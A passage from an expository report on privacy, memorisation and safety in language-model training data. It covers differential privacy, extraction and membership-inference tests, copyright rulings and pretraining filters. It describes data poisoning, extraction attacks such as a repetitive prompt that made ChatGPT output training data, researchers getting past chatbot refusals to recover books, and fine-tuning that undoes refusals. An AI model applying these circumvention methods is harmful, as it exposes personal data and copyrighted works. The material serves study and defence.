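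Private training needs enormous batches, and VaultGemma's figures show why. Each update used about 518,000 sequences, with σ at about 0.61. The noise on any one weight was tiny, but there were a billion weights, and its combined length after averaging was about

√(10⁹) × 0.61*C* / 518,000 ≈ 0.04*C*

The averaged gradient can be no longer than *C* and is usually much shorter, because the gradients of different examples point in different directions. With a batch of 500, the noise would have had a length of about 39*C* and obscured the gradient. In 100,000 updates, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight, compared with about 170 per weight for the larger Olmo 3 model.

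The researchers found no sign of memorisation when they tested the model on about a million training passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared had memorised some. However, the model performs worse on ordinary benchmarks.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
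| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now gives about the performance that non-private training gave five years earlier.

Later tests suggest that private training also reduces factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used a program to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific subjects, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% to 51.4% for three non-private Gemma models. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because none of the three matches VaultGemma in every other respect. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many weights, while Gemma 3 1B is similar in size but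 was trained with a newer recipe.

Their fine-tuning experiment is a fairer comparison because they trained the same model, GPT-J 6B, on the same articles with and without differential privacy. On articles about AI, 37.7% of claims were correct without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. On science articles, accuracy fell from 56.1% to about 53.5% at both values of ε. The program's verdicts did not always match those of human checkers, but the checkers also found more unsupported claims when the model was trained with privacy.

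Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, so a model that failed to learn a fact tends to invent one instead of leaving it out. A developer who monitored only perplexity could miss this, because the private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one but made more false claims.

Other research disagrees about how much performance a model must lose when it is trained privately. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning still loses several points on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, even when the developer trains only a small number of added weights. *Lap2* (2026) claims high performance at ε of 1 or less by using a different kind of noise. But it reports this for RoBERTa-Large and ViT, which mostly classify text and images, and choosing between a few labels is much easier than writing an accurate article.

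### What one record means

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on the unit it covers, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long page can fill several sequences. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and their accounting treats each repeated sequence as separate. If the same secret appears in *k* sequences, the simplest bound multiplies ε by *k*.

| What the observer asks about | Sequences | ε | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
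|---|---|---|---|
| A passage that appears once | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| A passage that appears twice | 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| A page split across five sequences | 5 | 10 | 99.995% |
| A person with 20 sequences of text | 20 | 40 | Practically 100% |

These are upper limits and again ignore δ. They show that the published guarantee hardly restricts what VaultGemma could reveal about a person who wrote a lot, not that the model does reveal who was in its training data. Deduplicating before private training strengthens the guarantee, because each copy removed lowers ε for whatever it contained.

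A developer could instead protect all of a person's texts together. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), this is common in industry, and the developer can do it either by keeping one text per person or by including all of a person's texts in the privacy accounting. Both methods require knowing who wrote each text, which web pages often don't show. Even when the authors are known, protecting each one does not protect a secret that several of them write about, such as a child's illness that both parents mention in emails.

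Other methods protect single words, for example by replacing them at random before training. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) explains that the privacy loss from each word adds up over a document. At ε = 1 per word, a page of 300 words would have a total ε of 300 by simple addition, which gives no meaningful protection. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a claim that a system is "differentially private" unless it comes with ε, δ and the unit being protected.

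The buyer needs to know which stage of training a privacy guarantee covers. A company that fine-tunes with privacy protections usually starts with a model that somebody else pretrained without them, and whatever that model memorised stays in it.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) raises the opposite complaint, that DP-SGD protects too much. DP-SGD guards against an observer who has the model's weights, but most users of a deployed chatbot see only its answers. If a service keeps its weights secret, a method that protects only the outputs might reduce accuracy less. VaultGemma's weights are public, however, so DP-SGD's stronger assumption about what an observer can see is right for that model.

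### The argument that large models cannot be safe

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that better engineering can't stop privacy protections from reducing accuracy. In their view, the most accurate models have to memorise huge amounts of text from unvetted users who differ greatly from one another. Training repeatedly averages these users' gradients, so if no method can average such varied data both privately and accurately, no method can train on it that way either.

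They support this with a known theorem. Suppose that each of *N* users supplies a list of *d* numbers, one for each weight, and that every list has a length of at most Δ. For any differentially private method of averaging, there is some set of lists for which the mean squared error is at least proportional to

*d*Δ² / (*N*² (log 2*d*)⁴)

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like the square root of *d*. The error would then grow like *d*²/*N*², ignoring the logarithm, so an accurate model would need far more users than weights. With a trillion weights, it would need more users than there are people.

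VaultGemma satisfies this condition, so it is not a counterexample. It has a billion weights and was trained on about 13 billion sequences, and its guarantee covers sequences rather than people. By the same reasoning, a model with a trillion weights would need more than a trillion sequences, or about 80 times as much text as VaultGemma used.

However, Δ does not have to grow with the number of weights, because DP-SGD clips every gradient to the length *C*. On the earlier formula, a model a thousand times larger could keep the noise at the same length with batches about 32 times larger, which would be very expensive but not impossible. The model would still lose accuracy, because clipping shrinks the largest gradients most, so the average of the clipped gradients differs from the true average. Accuracy is likely to fall most on unusual examples, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect varied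 users to supply.

The evidence suggests that a model has to be sensitive to individual documents to learn facts that few documents contain. The stronger claim about memorisation goes too far, because Olmo 3 had far too much training text to memorise all of it. Ramesh and colleagues tested how privacy affects the learning of rare facts by training GPT-2 on invented ones, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the pretrained version learned facts that appeared 15 times over the whole run. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 900 times, and at ε of 13 or less the model learned none of them. VaultGemma's low score on TriviaQA is consistent with this. But it also lost about a third of its score on HellaSwag, which tests common sense more than rare facts, so privacy seems to reduce general ability somewhat too.

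Ertan and van Dijk reach a related limit by a different route. For one pass through shuffled data in *M* updates, they prove that σ must be at least

1 / √(2 ln *M*)

or else an observer who sees every noisy update can detect whether a record was used much better than by guessing. With 100,000 updates, the threshold is about 0.21. Below it, the observer could wrongly accuse an absent record and wrongly clear a present one no more than about 27% of the time each, compared with 50% for a coin toss. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is well above the threshold, although it made about four passes through its data, which requires more noise than one. Ertan and van Dijk blame the limit on the assumption that the observer sees every update, which almost nobody outside the developer ever does. If researchers could prove good guarantees for an observer who sees only the final weights, developers might need less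 noise.

Similarly, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that poisoning can do more damage when honest users differ more from one another. Suppose that 100 users each send a number, 90 of them send −1 and ten send +1, and up to ten users may be lying. If the ten who sent +1 are lying, the honest average is −1. If ten of the 90 are lying, the honest average is about −0.78. No method can tell these cases apart, so any estimate of the honest average will be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them.

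Differential privacy offers some protection against data poisoning, because limiting the influence of each record also limits the influence of each poisoned one. But the guarantee is far too weak for the attacks that Souly and colleagues tested. At ε = 2 per document, 250 poisoned documents have a combined ε of 500, which permits almost any change in the model. The noise added during training might still stop a model from learning a backdoor in practice, as it stopped GPT-2 from learning facts that appeared hundreds of times, but the VaultGemma team reported no test of this.

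## Measuring what a trained model has memorised

Most developers train without differential privacy, so they have no proven limit on what their models could leak. To measure leakage, someone has to try to extract training data from the finished model, and the result depends a good deal on the method they use.

### Extraction and membership as measurements

Researchers infer what a model has memorised from its behaviour, because they can't read memorised text directly in the weights. In the usual extraction test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 words) of a passage from the training data and checks whether it continues with the next 50. In membership inference, the tester looks for signs that a particular item was in the training data, such as the model assigning higher probabilities to the item's tokens than to those of similar text.

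| Measurement | What the tester must have | Access to the model | What unseen text is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, one try | A training passage to split in two | Answers | Shows how often the model guesses a continuation |
| Extraction, as a probability | A training passage to split in two | Probability of each token, or a great many answers | Shows how often the model guesses a continuation |
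| Membership inference | The item in question | Usually the probability of each token | Shows how familiar an item looks when the model never trained on it |

A tester can mistake a predictable sentence for a memorised one if there is no unseen text for comparison. A model might finish the bicycle mechanic's sentence about tightening a spoke because many manuals contain the same sentence. Producing her phone number is much better evidence of memorisation, because general knowledge of bicycles doesn't help predict it.

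### Why one try understates the risk

A chatbot normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The standard extraction test removes this randomness by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each passage gets a single yes or no.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring a probability instead. The chance that the model produces an exact continuation in one try is

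*q* = Π P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where the product runs over the tokens of the continuation. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *q* in one pass, without generating any text. If each try is independent, the chance that the passage appears at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *q* is 1%. The number of tries needed for an even chance is

ln(1 − 0.5) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 68.97

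so the passage has an even chance of appearing within 69 tries, and a 90% chance within 230. A tester who sampled one answer would miss it 99 times out of 100. But if a thousand users happened to enter the same prompt, at least one of them would almost certainly see the passage. Someone looking for the mechanic's phone number does not need to get it first time either, since they can ring each number the model suggests.

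Greedy decoding can miss a passage that random sampling finds easily. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the most probable token was the correct one 36 times in a row. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the text diverged from the original. Random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens produced the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

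The team measured this gap on 10,000 examples from a collection of Enron emails that was in the open Pythia models' training data. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the examples, but the rate rose to 9.04% with enough tries. The figures for the 12-billion-weight model were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries.

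The greedy rate can overstate the risk from a user who tries only a few times. If a passage counts as extracted when the user has at least an even chance of seeing it, the smaller model's extraction rate reached its greedy rate only after more than 17 tries. Limiting queries therefore offers some protection, though not against people who share their results or open several accounts.

With enough tries, a model might produce almost any short text by luck. To check for this, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen. Only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of being produced within 500,000 tries, compared with 4.4% of the training examples. Most of the matches in the training data must therefore come from memorisation.

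Exact matching underestimates memorisation in a different way, because a copy with one changed comma does not count. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model produces any sufficiently close version of a passage. Including these versions raised the share of Wikipedia sequences that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no measurable risk of exact extraction had a more than 85% chance of being reproduced nearly word for word.

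### Repetition, size and the first attacks

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2021 that training text could be extracted from a language model in practice. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 contained training text, including some people's contact details. In 2023, Carlini and another team found that extraction rates rise with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the length of the prompt.

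Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern for size and repetition. The greedy rate on the Enron examples was 0.76% for the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, about a quarter of the rate for the 12-billion-weight model. Among phone numbers that appeared more than once in the training data, models reproduced the more repeated ones more often, and the greedy test underestimated the risk most for these. Deduplication helps because it reduces repetition, the one factor that a developer can reduce without making the model smaller.

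The standard test works badly on chatbots because post-training teaches them to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that post-training had hidden memorised text in ChatGPT without removing it. They used an unusual, repetitive prompt to make the chatbot stop conversing and output training data, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they searched a large collection of web text that OpenAI had probably used and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

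### Whole books in open models

Average extraction rates are usually low, and companies accused of copyright infringement cite them to argue that memorisation is a rare bug. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead measured extraction separately for each book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half of the 200 at random and the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

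For each book, the study started a new 100-token window every ten characters and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half of the window when given the first. It counted a probability of at least 0.1% as extraction. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because reaching it over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% per token, far higher than ordinary prose would get.

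Tests on unseen text support that threshold. The researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on books from Books3. Only copyright notices and famous quotations met the threshold. In one new novel, no other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, about a trillion times below the threshold.

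The table shows the share of each of two books that falls within extracted continuations, for three models trained on Books3. A continuation counts as extracted if the model's probability of producing it in one try is at least the percentage shown at the top.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | The same book, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | The same book, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
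| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sequences in a random sample of Books3. This average doesn't show how much memorisation varied between books. The model had memorised nearly all of one book but almost nothing of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*.

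In a separate experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it generate the rest in stages. It produced nearly the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, a result they call an extreme case.

A low result for a book can also be due to a short prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Other books yielded little more with longer prompts, so a low score does not always mean that a short prompt missed memorised text.

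Popular books are probably at extra risk of being memorised because websites quote them. But popularity can't explain why models of similar size differ so much on the same book. About 49% of *The Alchemist* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B. Nobody outside the companies that developed Qwen and DeepSeek knows whether they trained on the whole book, so the difference may come from the data, how the companies used it, or both.

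### Books in commercial chatbots

Commercial services add refusals and output filters that an open model may lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these safeguards stop extraction. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, from four services. They gave each service a short piece of a book's opening and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around refusals in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

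Their score counts only blocks of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and appear in the right order. If *m* is the number of matching words in those blocks, the score is

*m* / (number of words in the book)

For the first *Harry Potter* book, the best runs scored 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. These figures can't be used to rank the services by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each and report the most successful run. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nevertheless produced almost all of four books, two of them in copyright.

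The companies had not published their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues relied on the length of the matches as evidence that the books were in it. A model might produce a five-word phrase from a novel by coincidence, but it is very unlikely to produce thousands of words in order that way when given only the opening. The researchers chose books that are widely available in pirated collections, and they claim memorisation only of the text they recovered. They notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the services at the end of that period. All four companies have since released newer models, to which these results may not apply.

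Refusals hide memorised text without deleting it, and further training can expose it again. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuned models reproduced as much as 60% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore can't rely only on tests of the original chatbot.

### Why membership tests do little better than chance

The mechanic may only want to know whether a company trained on her page. Wang and colleagues report that membership inference, which seems the natural way to find out, barely beats random guessing on large language models in most settings.

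A page that appears only once among trillions of training tokens leaves only a faint trace in the model. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that repetition in ordinary language makes membership itself hard to define. If another site copied most of the mechanic's instructions, a model could predict her page well without having trained on it. The model could also have learned her phone number from a reworded copy, even though her original page was not in the corpus.

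Some earlier studies reported much better results, with an AUROC of about 0.8 (0.5 is no better than guessing), but they took their unseen texts from after the model's training ended. A test could therefore separate seen from unseen texts by mentions of recent events or by newer vocabulary, without detecting memorisation. When researchers drew both sets of texts from the same collection, the same kinds of test often did hardly better than guessing.

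The strongest tests correct for the fact that some text is easy for any model to predict. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, does this by training many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of documents. For any document, some of the reference models have trained on it and the others have not. The tester records how well each group predicts the document and then calculates

Λ = P(target's result | document used) / P(target's result | document not used)

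A value above 1 suggests that the target model trained on the document. Training even one large language model is expensive, so for years nobody knew whether weaker tests failed because they skipped this training or because there was little to detect.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this with over 4,000 models of 10 million to a billion weights in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They used 128 reference models in each of their main attacks. They trained on a public web dataset, with as many as 50 million documents per model, hundreds of times more than in earlier studies of this kind. When each model saw its data once, at 20 tokens per weight, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The model with 85 million weights was the easiest to attack, and the AUROC for the one with a billion weights was only 0.553.

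Training on the same data repeatedly made the attack more successful. Against a model with 44 million weights, the attack had an AUROC of 0.620 after one pass through the data, and 0.744 when the model instead trained on half the data twice. Against a model with 140 million weights, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Developers who repeat their best documents during pretraining may therefore make those documents easier to detect.

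For the 140-million-weight model, the researchers also examined the 1,000 documents that LiRA most strongly identified as training data. It was right about 713 and wrong about 287. Since half the documents in the pool were training data, such a result raises the odds of membership by a factor of

713 / 287 ≈ 2.5

If the mechanic had put the chance that the company used her page at 1%, a result like this would raise it to only about 2.4%. Her real test would probably be worse, because an outsider could not train 128 copies of a commercial model.

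### What a weak attack does not prove

An AUROC close to 0.5 might reflect a poor test rather than a model that protects privacy. LiRA clearly beat guessing in settings where attacks that used less compute had struggled, so if a developer tries only a low-compute attack and it fails, that is little evidence that a stronger one would fail too.

The average also hides differences between documents. Hayes and colleagues found that longer documents, and those used later in training, tended to be easier to identify. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' notes should therefore test those notes directly, because a reassuring average from pretraining would be weak evidence about them. In the same study, changing the random order of the training data could reverse the verdict on an individual document.

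Membership inference can also succeed on a document that is very hard to extract. Of the 713 documents that LiRA correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. The model was small and had seen its data only once, so larger models might behave differently. Still, a developer can't substitute one test for the other. Even if both attacks fail, a better attack might reveal more, whereas a differential privacy guarantee limits what any attack can reveal.

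### Whether a model contains its training data

If a model can reproduce a text, the law may treat the weights as containing a copy of it. Anyone who distributed the weights would then also distribute the copy, even if no user ever asked for the text. If the text contained personal data, data protection law would also apply to the model, not only to the corpus.

Regulators have disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores none, because training turns text into numerical relationships between tokens that no longer refer to a particular person. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood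 of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. A regulator must consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

The Board is concerned with whether personal data can be extracted from a model, whatever form the data takes inside the weights. It counts tests of extraction and membership inference as relevant evidence but sets no numerical threshold. If a model produced the mechanic's phone number once in 100 tries, a developer could hardly call that risk insignificant, although a single test using greedy decoding might miss it. The Board's approach seems the better one, because a stranger who obtains the number can ring her whether the model stored it as text or generated it from probabilities.

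A similar disagreement has been central to copyright cases. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the organisation that collects royalties for German songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. OpenAI argued that the models held statistical patterns from the whole dataset, not particular texts, and that users' prompts produced the outputs. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* adds that OpenAI also cited the randomness in how a chatbot chooses its words.

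The Munich court ruled mostly for GEMA and against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. Simple requests for the lyrics had produced long, nearly exact passages, which the court considered too complex to be a coincidence. It held that GEMA could prove memorisation by comparing these outputs with the songs and did not have to find the lyrics in the weights. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court treated the model's parameters as a "reproduction in any form", even though they stored the lyrics as probability values. It also refused to apply the EU's exception for text and data mining, which it said allows temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

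OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports its view that the court misunderstood the technology, because models learn statistical relationships and do not keep copies that anyone can simply retrieve. That describes most training text well, but it is a weak argument about text that a model reproduces almost word for word on request, because the statistical relationships are then specific enough to determine the text. The randomness in a model's answers does not help OpenAI's argument much either if most of those answers contain the lyrics.

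A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, partly because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Getty argued that the weights could be an infringing copy because Stability had copied photographs to make them, even if the finished model stored none. Stability replied that the weights could not be an infringing copy if they contained no copy.

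The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she agreed with Stability that a model is not an infringing copy if it does not store or reproduce the works. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

The Munich court also ruled on memorisation in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about a music generator. *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*, in The Munich Eye, reports that the judgment of 31 July 2026 prohibits Suno from producing close imitations of six German songs without permission. Suno must also pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). The court again found that memorisation in the model was copying, and compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains a recognisable picture or song.

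The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says that this directly contradicts the London ruling. The conflict may be smaller, because the courts considered different facts and applied different laws. In Munich, the models output the songs. In London, Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs, so the judge did not have to decide whether a memorised photograph would count as a copy.

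The comparison with an MP3 works well for a song that the model reproduces reliably, but less well for the model as a whole, because nobody can recover most of the training data from it. An MP3 player also produces the same song every time, while a model might produce a passage once in two tries or once in a thousand. The comparison doesn't settle how likely a reproduction must be before the law treats the weights as a copy.

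American courts have had less evidence of memorisation to consider. Ahmed and colleagues discuss two judgments which found that training can, within limits, be fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not offered compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model which has memorised a substantial part of a book may itself be a copy or a "derivative work". Fair use might still protect it, though perhaps less easily when a company distributes the weights. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work.

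They also argue that memorisation claims are poorly suited to class actions, in which one group of authors sues on behalf of many, because a court would have to examine each book and each model. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a lead plaintiff against Meta, yet the models tested had memorised almost none of his book.

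## Filtering harmful material from the training data

A page can be dangerous to train on because of what it teaches, even if the developer has the right to use it and it contains no personal details or planted text. It might be a paper on how a virus becomes more infectious, or a forum thread full of slurs. Many developers try to filter out such pages before pretraining, but researchers disagree about when this makes the finished model safer.

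### How to build a filter

The developer first has to define what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They took 24,453 research papers on such subjects from an existing collection as examples of what to remove, and 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep. Web pages rarely read like research papers, so the team also had a language model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web pages.

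Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, and any document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus. About 92% of documents pass this stage, which uses very little compute. A classifier then scores each remaining document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be dangerous. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

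The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed about 2% of the documents for the final stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used 0.0105, which removed about 5%, because they would rather lose harmless documents than miss dangerous ones. A developer can delete what the filter catches, have a language model rewrite it, or keep it with a warning tag.

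A classifier can score well on labelled examples and still be a poor filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers at Anthropic for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model given written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94.

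But when the team used the large model to double-check what the small model had flagged, the filter stopped working. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. Developers should therefore judge a filter by training a small model on the filtered data and testing what that model knows.

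### What the errors add up to

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 0.1% of them, or one million, are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It misses

0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

harmful documents and discards

0.01 × 999,000,000 ≈ 10,000,000

harmless ones. Only about one in 12 of the discarded documents is harmful, even though the filter is right about 99% of the time. China's pass marks for training data would not reveal whether this filter had done anything, because a corpus that is 99.9% acceptable would pass without it.

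Lowering the threshold catches more harmful documents but also discards more harmless ones. The error rates in this table are invented to illustrate this tradeoff.

| Threshold | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10,000 | 50 million |

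A filter is most often wrong about harmless documents that resemble harmful ones. A weapons filter will discard lectures on vaccines, and a toxicity filter will discard posts by people describing the abuse they have received. These losses can matter even if they amount to only 1% of the corpus, whereas random losses of that size hardly would.

The losses can also fall more heavily on one group, and O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies of cultural bias in this kind of filtering. Suppose that 1% of the billion documents are in a minority dialect that the people who labelled the examples did not know well, and that the filter wrongly flags 10% of these documents but only 0.9% of the others. It would discard a million documents in the dialect, yet its overall rate of false alarms would be about 1%. A developer can find this problem only by measuring the error rate separately for each group.

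### Removing dangerous knowledge

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from attempts to keep a model from learning a subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Models can often guess the answers to such questions, and always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the full test. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the team presented each option separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability.

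| Filter | Options shown together | Options scored separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Search for terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Search for terms, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so the filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They still scored above chance on the first, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. Filtering did not clearly reduce their general ability. However, the experts who wrote the questions drew on some of the same papers the team used to build the filter. The result therefore shows what a filter can do when its builders have good examples of the material they want to remove.

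Anthropic's study found a smaller effect. At the threshold the team chose, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose. The study calls this a 33% reduction because it measures the fall against the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so this is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that had a lot.

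After Anthropic's study came out, O'Brien welcomed the agreement between the two teams but found it hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*). OpenAI nevertheless wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weights model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies like OpenAI are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well these filters work.

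### Resistance to retraining

Developers can also teach a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, which is much cheaper than pretraining it again. But refusals only hide knowledge, as they did with memorised books, so anyone who can download an open model can recover it by fine-tuning. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) similarly questioned whether a model could ever fully "forget" what it had learned in pretraining. Further training on other text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but some prompts still produced toxic text.

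To test whether filtering is harder to undo than other safeguards, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the dangerous papers that had served as examples for the filter. They compared the filtered models with ones protected by circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the alternatives. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about weapons.

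Even so, 305 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The team acknowledges that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect collecting good data to be the harder part, and note that the dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for the test questions, so an attacker who needed only the papers might spend much less.

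### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard each one whole. If the bicycle mechanic's page included a paragraph on treating a broken wrist, a filter for medical text would either remove her advice about wheels or leave in the medical advice. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that removes only the relevant tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology.

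They needed a label for every token, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. To label examples, they used a tool that splits a language model's activations into features with short descriptions, and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features. They also marked neighbouring tokens that activated medical features more weakly, so that the filter would catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier to apply similar labels to the entire corpus.

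The filter can either mask a flagged token or remove it. Masking leaves the token in the model's context but gives the model no training signal for predicting it. Removal also replaces the token with a neutral placeholder, which hides the information completely but makes the surrounding sentence harder to follow.

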